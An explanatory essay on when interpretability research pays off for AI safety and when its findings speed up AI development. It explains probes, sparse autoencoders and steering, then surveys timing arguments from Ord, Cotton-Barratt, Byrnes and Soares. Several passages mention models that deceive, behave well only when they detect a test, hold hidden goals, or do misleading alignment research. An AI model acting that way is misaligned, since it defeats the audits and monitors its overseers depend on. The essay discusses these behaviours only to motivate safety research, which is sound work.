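# When interpretability research pays off for AI safety, and when it speeds up AI

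## What interpretability offers, what it may cost, and why the dates matter

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal activations and weights. Most of it now concerns large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and software agents. A network's weights are the billions of numbers set during training. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights each time it processes text. Mechanistic interpretability, the field's most ambitious branch, aims to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside the network.

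Many people who work on AI safety consider interpretability one of their best hopes because it might reveal that a model is dangerous before anyone releases it. Some of them also suspect that it helps developers build stronger models sooner. Whether interpretability research does more good than harm depends heavily on when each effect occurs.

Such research is needed because of the way developers make these systems. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts them with ordinary software. A video game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there, but nobody wrote the rule by which a language model picks one word over another. Training adjusts the model's weights until its outputs are good, without providing an explanation of how it produces them. Amodei compares this to growing a plant, where the grower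 sets the conditions but cannot predict the exact shape.

### Three tools for looking inside a model

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as adding information from other tokens and the result of a further calculation on that token alone. Researchers can therefore treat the vector after any layer as a sum of contributions and try to separate them. They record the vectors while the model runs, look for patterns, and change the numbers to see whether the output changes. This is difficult because a raw vector is "opaque to a human reader" (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of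 LLM Activations*).

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from a model's activations. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses a typical one. The model has to answer "True" or "False", and the probe predicts the answer from x, the vector of activations at the last token before the answer. The probe computes σ(w·x + b), where w and b are learned in training and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If x is (0.2, 1.5, −0.3), w is (0, 2, 0) and b is −1, then w·x + b is 2 and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the probe gives "True" a probability of 88%. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

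A probe finds only what its maker thought to look for. Reading off whatever else a vector contains is harder, because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons (a neuron is, roughly, one entry in a vector). Each concept is spread over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many unrelated concepts. Researchers call this superposition. For example, a network with two neurons could represent three concepts as directions pointing to twelve, four and eight o'clock on a dial: (0, 1), (0.87, −0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5). The second neuron responds to all three, so you can't tell from it alone which concept is present.

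A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that untangles such mixtures. It rewrites each vector as a longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the vector from that list. Researchers train it to keep the rebuilding error low and the list as empty as possible. On the dial, a trained autoencoder could multiply the incoming vector with each of the three directions and set negative results to zero. The vector (0, 1) gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which becomes (1, 0, 0), meaning only twelve o'clock. In a real model, the entries that have a consistent meaning are called features. Anthropic found one that stands for "genres of music that express discontent". Amodei puts the count for Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, at over 30 million features, and thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Researchers are still developing the method,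 and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new variant in June.

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. An activation vector x becomes x + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. To get a direction for politeness, for example, researchers can subtract the average activations over many rude replies from the average over many polite ones. They can also take v from a sparse autoencoder feature. Anthropic made "Golden Gate Claude" by amplifying the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Steering provides some of the causal evidence that a probe lacks, because it shows that adding a direction can change behaviour.

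Interpretability teams differ in how much of a model they hope to explain. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) distinguishes ambitious reverse-engineering from "pragmatic interpretability", which starts from a safety problem and uses whatever method helps. This matters for timing because a team can finish a narrow tool long before anyone understands a whole model.

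### How the work could reduce risk

An AI system is misaligned when it acts on aims its developers did not intend. A critical system is one capable enough that its misalignment could cause a catastrophe. Interpretability has a safety payoff when it reduces the risk from misalignment, for example by letting a developer catch a misaligned model before release.

That example is a case of auditing, which means examining a finished model before people rely on it. Amodei wants something like a brain scan that has a high probability of finding tendencies to deceive or seek power, as well as weaknesses that let users trick the model into giving forbidden help. Developers would scan a model, correct it with further training, and scan it again. Ordinary testing can miss deception because a deceptive model may behave well whenever it detects a test, and its answers about its own intentions are unreliable.

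Monitoring continues after the audit, while the model is in use. Developers already read what their models write, including the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. White-box monitoring also tracks the model's internal activations. For example, a developer might run a probe for deception on every reply and pass the suspicious ones to a person. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, white-box monitoring may become more important because models do more of their problem-solving outside their written reasoning as they improve.

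Interpretability can also help after something has gone wrong. If an AI agent breaks into a computer system, its developer will want to know whether it misread an instruction or understood and ignored it. The two faults need different fixes, but the log of the agent's actions may look the same in both cases. Lindsey says Anthropic's interpretability team currently carries out such investigations and also tries to predict how a given kind of training will change a model's behaviour.

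### How the work could speed up AI

A capability spillover is the use of an interpretability result to make AI systems stronger, cheaper or faster to develop. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda for the field, discusses more efficient architectures, faster inference and better training as possible uses of interpretability.

A network's architecture is the plan of which calculations it performs and in what order. Researchers who know how a network does a task, and where it struggles, can look for an architecture that does the task better. Christopher Potts of Stanford University gives an example in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). Early language models marked the position of each word in a way that worked badly for long texts. Researchers studied what the models had learned about position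 and devised better schemes, which helped make today's very long inputs possible. Potts calls this interpretability "in a broad sense". A count of spillovers will be higher if it includes every careful study of a network than if it includes only formal reverse-engineering.

Inference means running a trained model. If researchers can tell which parts of a network contribute little to a given answer, engineers can skip or compress those parts during inference and serve the same model at lower cost. This also leaves more computing power for experiments and for training the next model.

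Debugging of training is harder to classify as safety or capabilities work. A method that traces a model's dishonesty to certain training examples could presumably trace its poor arithmetic in the same way. The survey by Zhang and colleagues sorts the applications of mechanistic interpretability under alignment, capability and efficiency, and all three use a common set of methods for locating and steering parts of a model. A research team therefore cannot avoid spillovers into capabilities just by choosing a "safe" tool.

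Interpretability research could also speed up AI less directly. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a 2023 forum post, raises the possibility that a basic finding about neural networks prompts ideas for stronger ones, even if its discoverers didn't intend this. Interpretability could also help fund further development by opening new markets to explainable models. Amodei notes that the law requires explanations for some decisions, such as mortgage assessments, and that this keeps opaque models out of the business.

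### Why a tally of benefits and costs is not enough

Each benefit or harm of interpretability research can matter a lot or not at all depending on when it arrives, so comparing them requires dates. For example, an audit method that could prevent a catastrophe is worth little if it is ready in 2030 and the dangerous system arrives in 2028.

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed speeding up technologies that lower the risk of human extinction and holding back those that raise it, whereas others had wanted to slow technology as a whole. He called this differential technological development. The EA Forum's *Differential progress* describes a wider version that covers progress of every kind. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the idea to AI. It recommends delaying advanced AI and investing in safety research, and warns that getting everyone to coordinate would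 be difficult. Interpretability is hard to place in this policy because a single result can both lower and raise the risk.

Michael Aird's *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* (2021) separates several reasons for wanting a risky technology later, two of which bear directly on interpretability. The first is ordering, which is about whether a particular safeguard exists before the technology that needs it. Interpretability research improves the ordering when it pays off for safety. The second is distance from now, which is about how much time remains for safety efforts of every kind, including rules and institutions that nobody has yet designed. Interpretability research reduces that time when it speeds up AI.

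The size of that shortening is the acceleration, meaning how much sooner critical systems arrive than they would have without a piece of research. It is hard to work out what would have happened without the research. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* frames the question as how much effort will go into exploiting a technique, and with what results, compared with the world in which its inventor does not publish. If a rival laboratory would have found the same technique two months later, publication brings it forward by only two months, however valuable it is. The technique must also contribute to state-of-the-art models to bring critical systems closer. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* notes that an advance may owe something to interpretability and still contribute nothing to those models.

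A hypothetical project shows how the dates interact. A team starts work in month 0 and in month 12 publishes a finding about how language models keep track of long documents. From month 24, developers use it to make their leading models cheaper to run, and they spend the savings on further development. If critical systems would otherwise have arrived in month 36 or later, they now arrive three months sooner. The finding also contributes to an audit for hidden goals, but the audit needs more research and becomes reliable only in month 60.

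| Critical systems arrive without the project | They arrive with it | Effect of the spillover | State of the audit on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 18 | Month 18 | None: leading models do not use the finding yet | Not ready |
| Month 36 | Month 33 | Three months lost | 27 months too late |
| Month 62 | Month 59 | Three months lost | One month too late |
| Month 120 | Month 117 | Three months lost | Ready for 57 months |

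Everyone else's safety work would have continued during the lost months. If critical systems were due in month 36, the project has only made matters worse. If they were due in month 120, the world gives up three months for a tested audit, which may well be a good trade. If they were due in month 62, the three-month speedup means they arrive before the audit is ready. Had the team kept the finding from other developers, the audit would have been ready two months before the systems.

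A real payoff would usually come gradually. Amodei says that every advance in interpretability improves the ability to diagnose models, so a half-finished audit might catch some problems in month 33. The payoff would therefore depend on dates less sharply than the table suggests, though it would still depend on them.

Nobody knows which row is correct. AI researchers commonly use "timeline" to mean a person's probability distribution over the date when critical systems arrive. The net sign of a piece of research is whether it lowers or raises total risk, counting both payoffs and spillovers. Two people can agree on every fact about the invented project and still disagree about its net sign if one puts most of the probability near month 36 and the other near month 120.

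### The two claims about timing

The table used assumed dates of month 24 for the spillover and month 60 for the audit. Critics of interpretability research claim that spillovers typically come first and payoffs last. An engineer can try a new architecture on a small model and see within days whether the score improves, without fully understanding why. A reliable audit, by contrast, has to find nearly every dangerous model, including those that hide what they are doing, and the systems it is ultimately for do not exist yet. Comments by Potts, a champion of the field, in August 2025 partly fit the critics' claim. He could name several improvements to models that came from interpretability but no safety successes, though he was hopeful about safety in the long run. However, Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that present-day safety work already needs interpretability.

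Defenders of interpretability research answer that it must start early because it needs serial time. Each step depends on the one before, so adding staff cannot replace calendar time. Amodei's history of the field fits this claim. Researchers began with neurons in image models and moved to language models, where superposition held them up for a while. Sparse autoencoders then gave them features, which let them begin to trace circuits, the chains of features through which a model gets from a question to an answer. But this sequence does not prove that the steps had to take as long as they did, or that a larger field could not have taken several of them at once.

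Both claims can be true, and deciding when to start is hardest for someone who accepts both. An early start gives the spillovers more years to reach leading models, but the audit may be unfinished when critical systems arrive if work begins late.

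## Early arguments about when safety research should be done, 2014 to 2021

Researchers were arguing about the timing of safety work before most of today's interpretability research existed. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked how the value of work against threats to humanity's survival depends on when it is done. He described one effect that favours waiting and four that favour starting early.

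### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

Nearsightedness is the effect that favours waiting. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help against it. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may learn that AI was not the most serious risk, that she worked on the wrong part of it, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. Better tools might also have made the work easier later. Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

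Three of the effects on the other side concern work that makes later work better or more plentiful:

- Course setting means finding out that an effort is heading in the wrong direction and redirecting it. The sooner this happens, the less labour goes to waste.
- Self-improvement is a lasting gain in ability, such as a degree or a better-run organisation. An early gain leaves more years in which to use it.
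- Growth is work that brings in more workers or money. Ord thought that an early hour spent on building a movement could well produce a hundred extra hours of labour later.

The fourth effect is serial depth, which is another name for the need for serial time. Ord compares it to building a skyscraper, where builders have to finish the structure of one storey before they can start the next. Defenders of early interpretability research rely most on this effect, which is also the one Ord was least certain of. The business examples he knew spanned a couple of years at most, and he could not say how the benefit compared with the danger of working on the wrong problem.

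Ord expected roughly human-level AI to be a long way off. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of it was 2040, and among a group of leading researchers it was 2050. He therefore recommended that people spend about a decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most of the specific research until later. He made exceptions for early research that might show whether a risk is credible, earn the subject academic respect, or give donors something concrete to support, but he valued such research mainly for its effect on later work.

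On this view, an interpretability project in 2014 was worth doing mostly for the researchers it trained and the attention it attracted. However, Ord's list leaves out spillovers. In his account, early research can be wasted, but it never makes the danger arrive sooner. Spillovers are a second reason to wait, even for research that turns out to address the right problem.

### Planning for an unknown date

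Ord's advice is much less attractive if AI might arrive within a few years. Owen Cotton-Barratt, of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered this possibility in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). If AI comes soon, only the people already working on safety can help, so each of them makes up a larger share of the total effort than if many people had decades to prepare.

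His model compares the value of an extra unit of work aimed at each of two scenarios. In scenario S, roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years (by 2035). In scenario L, it arrives 20 to 70 years from the time of writing. The value of the extra work is the probability p of the scenario multiplied by the chance that the work solves the safety problem.

To estimate that chance, Cotton-Barratt starts from the fact that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten. He therefore assumes that the probability of success rises with the logarithm of the resources spent. Going from 10 to 20 researcher-years then helps as much as going from 100 to 200. An extra researcher-year is worth an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is the total that everyone will have spent by the deadline. A further factor, n, measures how relevant today's work will be, which is where nearsightedness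 comes in. The ratio of the two values is

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at his institute. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival as to late arrival, and that total resources would be ten times as large in the late scenario. By these estimates, work aimed at early arrival is about three times as valuable as work aimed at late arrival (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3).

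This calculation assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes nearly the opposite, that each field grows exponentially from the work it has already received. A 1% boost today therefore remains a 1% boost until the deadline, so the relevant comparison is between the amounts of past work. The median estimate was that the late scenario had received three times as much. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work aimed at late arrival is about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival.

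He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two. The inputs are also very uncertain. The first model gives a ratio of about 0.12 with the lowest estimate anyone gave for each term, and 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work is better than the other by several orders of magnitude, and tentatively suggested that early scenarios deserved more attention than they were getting. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) has since challenged the idea that effort achieves more when AI arrives soon.

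Interpretability fits this model awkwardly because the logarithmic curve depends only on how much work is done, not on the order in which it has to be done. An audit that needs fifteen years of successive steps will not be ready in ten, however neglected the field was. So the argument for preparing for early arrival favours interpretability tools that could be useful within a few years. It gives much weaker support to reverse-engineering whole networks, although that part of the field has the strongest claim to need an early start.

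### Work that cannot wait until the end

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought some safety work was urgent even if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, was far off. In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), he describes how AGI might go wrong. He expects AGI to learn its goals from rewards and to keep learning while in use. Its goals could differ from the ones its designers tried to reward, and they could change after years of good behaviour.

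Nearsightedness should matter less once such a system exists, because researchers can examine it directly. Byrnes doubts this would be enough, since researchers might be able to reproduce an AGI's misbehavior at will and still not know how to correct it. Meanwhile, more and more groups would be learning to build the same kind of system.

Byrnes gives two reasons for starting research even if we knew AGI was a century away. First, some options close over time. For instance, persuading the world to take a safer route to AGI gets harder as people invest in a less safe one. Second, some tasks take many years, such as working out the basic concepts of a field or creating a near-universal scientific consensus. He doesn't list interpretability tools among these slow tasks, though he does count interpretability among the most promising directions for a solution.

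Byrnes extended the argument in a later post, *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, where he answers people who would save their resources for the final stretch, when researchers will know more. He agrees that they will, and that some work has to wait, since nobody can check AGI source code that does not exist yet. But he argues that those researchers will be in a hurry, because a less careful developer may go ahead if they delay. They can't make up for lost time by hiring a hundred times as many people, because most of the new staff would need training, and complex tools take time to design, test and debug. He cites a list of 200 interpretability projects as an example of work that people could already do.

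This is a good argument for having trained people and working tools before the final stage of AI development. The century-long version of the argument is weaker for interpretability than for scientific consensus, because a consensus about the nature of a risk could survive several changes in technology, while a tool built for one type of network may not.

### Does safety research keep pace when AI speeds up?

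Byrnes's point about hiring raises the question of whether adding people speeds up safety research less than it speeds up the rest of AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, claimed that it does in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* (2013). He expected safe AI to depend on mathematical insights that build on one another, and thought developers could assemble unsafe AI from many separately made pieces. A richer world can pay for more people and more computing power, and he thought both would help unsafe AI more. He concluded that slower economic growth would be good for safety.

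Readers objected that institutions such as peer review already let many people share work that seems naturally serial. One suspected that progress in computer chips was more serially limited than safety research, because the chip industry already had plenty of money and safety research did not. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky, accepts his premise but draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that growth without a larger population lets each person get more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several people would otherwise have divided up, which should help the work that is hard to divide.

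The disagreement persisted into 2020, when several well-informed researchers were comfortable leaving much of the problem for later. Rohin Shah's newsletter *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* (2020) summarises conversations with four of them, including Shah and Paul Christiano. They were more optimistic about solving the problem in the future, when people would know more about it and have evidence from powerful systems. They also expected the wider machine learning community to work on it as the evidence grew. If they are right, many people will join late, and it matters a great deal whether they can contribute to safety research.

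Christiano had considered the effect of a general speedup a year earlier. In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin asked him about making all AI progress, including safety, 20% faster. Christiano, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, replied that this "doesn't matter that much from an alignment perspective" and would mostly bring everything forward. He saw smaller effects in both directions, such as changes in how much computing hardware or political change the world would have seen by the time powerful AI arrived, but found them hard to reason about. He thought the main benefit would be to people and animals living in the next hundred years.

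His answer depends on safety research speeding up in proportion to AI development. For example, a safety method might need 11 more years of work when dangerous AI is 12 years away. If both go 20% faster, the method is ready after about 9.2 years and the AI arrives after 10, so the method still comes first. If AI development goes 20% faster but safety work can't speed up, the AI arrives a year before the method.

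A capability spillover from interpretability is closer to the second case, unless the same result also speeds up the safety work. Christiano's view therefore gives little reassurance about spillovers. In the same interview, he drew a related distinction between work that mainly changes when AI arrives and work that changes how well its development goes. He thought people who care about the long term should be choosy and look for the latter.

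### Interpretability before transformers

A change in the design of language models soon tested these arguments. When Ord wrote, many of the best language models were recurrent networks, which process text in order and carry a running memory from one step to the next. The most popular kind was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which has memory cells and gates that control what each cell stores, forgets and outputs. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and within a few years it had displaced the LSTM in leading language models. A transformer has no such cells or gates and uses the earlier tokens directly.

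In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux operating system, then examined how individual memory cells behaved as the network processed text. One cell's value started high at the beginning of each line and fell until the next line began. Another cell switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on for about 230 characters, although the training method could only pick up connections across 100 characters directly. They also measured how often each gate was nearly open or nearly shut, and found some cells that kept their contents almost perfectly.

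The gate measurements, and any map of which LSTM cell does what, became useless for understanding the leading models because transformers lack those parts. Some software from the period was also tied to the LSTM architecture. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) lets a user select a phrase, see which memory values stay high throughout it, and find other passages with a similar pattern.

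The method was easier to reuse. Researchers still look for a part of the network that responds to something recognisable, collect the texts that activate it, and form a hypothesis about its role. The main obstacle was also visible early. Strobelt and colleagues note that people who studied LSTMs had found some interpretable patterns "but also significant noise". Researchers later proposed superposition as an explanation for why so many neurons in transformers look like noise, though it may not account for everything researchers saw in LSTMs.

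Work on image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, contributed more clearly to later research. Amodei's history of the field describes a neuron that detected cars partly by the wheels underneath. That circuit doesn't help explain a language model, but researchers kept the idea of explaining a network through features and the connections between them, along with the expertise they had gained. Chris Olah, who led much of this research, helped found Anthropic and turned to language models there in 2021. His team still had to develop new mathematics and software for transformers.

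Ord's account fits this record fairly well. The specific results lost most of their value, as his point about nearsightedness predicts, while the skills and the research community lasted. How much time the early work saved is less clear. Researchers who began with transformers in 2021 might have worked out the same methods in a year or two, or might have been stuck for much longer without people who had already spent years looking inside networks. The record is also evidence against betting narrowly on AI arriving early. Cotton-Barratt had suggested that such a bet might require assumptions about the kind of AI that would arrive, and in 2015 a natural assumption would have been the LSTM, which transformers later largely replaced.

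The change of architecture also limited how much this research sped up AI. Karpathy and colleagues complained that poor understanding of recurrent networks "limits our ability" to design better ones, so improving AI was part of the purpose from the start. Any trick for building a better LSTM lost most of its value when developers moved to transformers. General insights about what networks need to remember could have outlived the LSTM, just as the general methods of interpretability did. Early research is therefore least likely to speed up AI when its findings apply only to systems that will soon be obsolete, but such findings are also the least likely to help with a critical system.

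## The argument that serial time is the scarce resource, 2022 to 2023

Ord had named serial depth as a reason to start safety research early, though he was unsure how much it mattered. Nate Soares thought it mattered enormously. In 2022 he was running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for theoretical work on AI safety. He focused on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He kept meeting researchers who said their work advanced AI capabilities but advanced alignment more, so it was good on balance. Soares thought most such work did more harm than good.

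Both sides could appeal to Bostrom's principle of differential technological development. Soares thought the researchers were comparing their total progress on alignment with their total progress on capabilities, when it mattered more which part of the alignment work they had advanced.

### A model with 1,000 person-years

Soares divided research into serial work, whose steps have to follow one another, and parallelizable work, which more people can finish sooner.

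In his toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in pieces that take one person five years each, so 180 people could do them all in five years. The other 100 form four strands of 25 years each, which can run in parallel but can't be shortened. If N people (up to 180) work on the first part, it takes 900/N years, and the whole project takes that long or 25 years, whichever is longer. When N is 36, both parts take 25 years. Adding more people finishes the first part earlier but doesn't shorten the project.

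The serial strands need 25 years, so if AGI is 26 years off, there is one year to spare. A research programme that completes all 900 parallelizable years of work but brings AGI forward by two years leaves only 24 years for the strands, and the project fails. Soares calls the two-year speedup "a death sentence".

Research that helps alignment more than capabilities is therefore not justified by that fact alone. Suppose a project produces two units of alignment progress for every unit of capabilities progress. If the alignment work is parallelizable, other people could have done it later, but nobody can recover the years of serial work lost because capabilities advanced sooner.

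Because the model fixes the date of AGI, the speedup matters more in it than it would for someone who doesn't know when AGI will come. If AGI were due in 20 years, the strands wouldn't be finished in time even without the speedup, and if it were due in 40, they would be finished even with it. The two years change the outcome only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between year 25 and year 27. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 50 years would give that a 4% chance.

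The parallelizable work also has to be ready. Suppose it has a 60% chance of being ready without the programme. With a 50% chance of enough serial time, the chance of success is then 50% × 60%, or 30%. The speedup cuts the 50% to 46%, so the programme breaks even if it raises the chance that the parallelizable work is ready to a little over 65%. Giving up serial time can therefore be reasonable when the parallelizable work is in real doubt, though Soares thought that work wasn't the bottleneck.

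He said his real picture was more complicated than the model, but he expected the serial part to be long. He found it hard to imagine general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, without someone retreating for years to rethink the basic concepts. He also thought that technical fields often develop around subtly wrong ideas that only a new generation manages to replace. If alignment needs three rounds of this, he thought, even 25 years would be fast. He expected a handful of years at best once a rudimentary AGI existed, partly because several groups would make the same discoveries and partly because secrets would leak.

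### Where interpretability belongs in the model

Soares's clearest example of parallelizable work was close to interpretability. If people managed to build comprehensible AI systems and good transparency tools, many researchers could study what the first artificial mind was thinking and how. He doubted that things would get that far, but if they did, he could imagine most of the person-years in alignment going into this work. His clearest example of serial work was developing a theoretical understanding of minds and optimization. He thought people might need much of that understanding before they could reliably aim an AGI at a chosen task. He placed much of modern alignment research somewhere between the two, with more people able to work in parallel on research that is closer to observing how existing systems behave.

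His example assumes the transparency tools already exist, and building them could be slow. A commenter argued that parts of interpretability are serial, such as working out how to interpret transformers at all and deciding how to formalise the results. The commenter also mentioned SoLU, a change to the calculation inside each neuron, which Anthropic had recently found made more neurons interpretable. Later developments fit both views. Researchers needed the idea of superposition before they could design sparse autoencoders, but many people could then examine different features in parallel.

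On Soares's model, the case for early interpretability research depends heavily on whether the work can be done in parallel. If most of it can, a large workforce could do it in the last few years before AGI, and doing it earlier risks spillovers that leave less time for research that must be done serially, so the model counts against starting early. If interpretability itself needs 25 years of serial work, and AGI is 26 years away, researchers can delay starting by one year at most.

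A mixed case seems more likely than either. Suppose the tools take 15 years of successive steps, while the theory of how to give an AI a goal takes 25. Interpretability then needs an early start, because nobody could build the tools in a final five-year rush. But it also has about ten years of slack, and a two-year spillover from it would still leave the theory unfinished. On this model, a spillover is justified only if interpretability's serial steps lie on the critical path (the longest chain of dependent steps) or its findings shorten the work on that path.

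Soares made an exception of roughly this kind for agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have and pursue goals. He accepted that it might also advance capabilities, but he considered it much more serial than most alignment work, and he thought that a result powerful enough to improve AI would also solve much of the alignment problem. The people doing it were also less likely to publish record-breaking AI systems, and mainstream developers were paying it little attention. He did not list interpretability as another exception, although another forum user noted that he and MIRI had been broadly in favour of interpretability research.

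The balance could also change as the tools improve. One reader thought publishing findings about superposition was clearly beneficial, but worried about tools that can decode the algorithms in a large network. Such a tool might reveal the beginnings of a general problem-solving procedure, which every developer with the tool could find and try to strengthen. The same advance would then improve audits and increase the spillover.

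### Serial steps on the way to AGI

Soares didn't break down the work of building AGI in the same way. A commenter asked whether that work has serial parts too. If it does, those parts determine when AGI arrives, and an interpretability finding that speeds up only the parallelizable parts makes AGI arrive little or no sooner. The commenter suspected that Soares saw few serial steps left, since many people expected to reach AGI with something like existing methods.

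Yudkowsky had assumed as much when he argued for slower economic growth in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*. Paul Christiano objected in the comments that the argument relied on a very long list of claims, which were unlikely to all be true. Yudkowsky replied with odds of between two and four to one that safe AI involves problems of insight that are harder to divide up than the work on unsafe AI, so even he left a 20% to 33% chance that this asymmetry doesn't exist.

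The economist Phil Trammell has since described the serial steps in AI development in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He explains that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Doubling all of a factory's inputs can double its output of the same goods, but two research teams that write the same paper add only one paper to human knowledge. In his example of a robot factory, no number of today's engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. AI research has similar limits, because training a model involves calculations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten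 an individual experiment.

This gives the commenter's objection only limited support. Trammell thinks that technology has usually advanced only as fast as the supply of researchers and equipment allowed, and that problems of dividing the work may matter much more once AI systems do the research. As long as equipment is the limit, a spillover that lets models run on less compute frees chips for further experiments, which brings AGI closer. An interpretability finding could also remove a serial step, for instance by explaining why a training run failed and sparing developers another round of trial and error. So serial steps in AI development would weaken Soares's argument, but they wouldn't make every spillover harmless.

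### Does alignment need theory first?

Another commenter noticed that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics or theory, where work is unusually serial. The commenter argued that engineering is much easier to divide up, citing the speed of technological progress in wartime. A reader replied that engineers need a well-specified problem, and that alignment researchers did not yet know what a solution would involve even in principle. Once someone had worked that out, many engineers could work on the rest in parallel.

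The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* takes the opposite view. It argues that too little effort is going into aligning superhuman systems, but treats the task as a machine learning problem that researchers can study scientifically as models advance. If so, much of the work consists of experiments that many teams can run at once. Interpretability does not clearly support either view, since sparse autoencoders depended on theory but researchers can train and test a probe without much of it.

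One reader agreed that alignment might need deep concepts but still preferred to bet on experiments. The reader argued that if safety requires decades of theory and AGI is coming sooner, people are probably doomed whatever they work on, so they may as well act as if experiments are enough. This is sensible advice about what to study, but it is a poor defence of spillovers, because if safety does require decades of theory, slowing AI down is one of the few things that could still help.

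It may also be hard to tell in advance which work is serial. A commenter pointed out that Soares's advice to favour serial work assumes that somebody can identify it and assign researchers to it, but this knowledge may come from parallelizable research. Inexpensive experiments on current models could show that one of the four strands is unnecessary, or reveal a fifth.

Soares also assumed that people must solve alignment for AGI before AGI arrives. Another commenter suggested that a series of partial solutions might be enough. Researchers would align a system of roughly human ability, using methods that need not work on anything stronger, then use that system to help align its successor, and so on. The commenter called this "alignment escape velocity". Alignment methods would have to stay ahead of capabilities at every stage, so developers would have to agree not to build systems they can't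 yet align, and progress from human level to far beyond it would have to take years. An interpretability tool would then have to work on only the next model, a much smaller task than understanding every possible AGI. However, the tool would also have to catch an assistant that does misleading alignment research, since an undetected failure at one stage could spoil all the later ones. AI assistants might also shorten some of the serial steps.

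### Whether alignment researchers stack

Soares's second reason to expect slow progress was that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled researchers would not finish in about a quarter of the time. He saw each capable newcomer set off in a new direction. Yudkowsky's and Christiano's research programmes did not reinforce each other, and a third leading researcher, John Wentworth, sped up neither of them. Assistants and close collaborators might make one such researcher about twice as fast. Soares had tried several ways of getting research leaders to work in the same direction, and all of them had failed.

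Soares illustrated the problem with another toy model, in which every leader's approach would succeed but only after 30 years of study, so a hundred leaders take as long as one. A reader objected that it was odd to give every approach the same fixed length. If the time each takes is random, with an average of 30 years and the same chance of success in every year, then the first of n independent approaches succeeds after 30/n years on average, and ten leaders would need only three years. But another commenter noted that Soares is still right if each approach needs some minimum time. For example, if success is impossible in the first 20 years and takes another ten on average after that, ten leaders need 20 + 10/10 = 21 years on average, because adding leaders shortens only the time after the minimum.

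Other readers blamed the research community rather than the problem. One said that academic journals require researchers to build on earlier work, while alignment forums reward them for reinventing it. Another thought that good researchers should expect to fail at managing teams, because management is a separate skill. Even researchers who don't collaborate save their successors some time by mapping the problem and reporting dead ends.

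Katja Grace's argument in *Economic growth and parallelization of work* suggests a different remedy, letting each researcher get more done before someone else has to start again from scratch. Forum users' suggestions for doing this included expert tutors and someone to mow the researcher's lawn. This remedy would help if progress depends on a long chain of reasoning in a single mind, but less so if, as Soares suspected, the field has to wait for younger people who see the problem differently.

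The people Soares named mostly had research programmes of their own, so they are a poor guide to interpretability. Interpretability researchers often use the same methods on the same models, and a newcomer can try an existing probe on a new behaviour without adopting a whole theory of alignment. This makes the field easier to expand later, which weakens the argument that interpretability must start early, except for the methods and training that newcomers would need.

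### How much a small speedup matters

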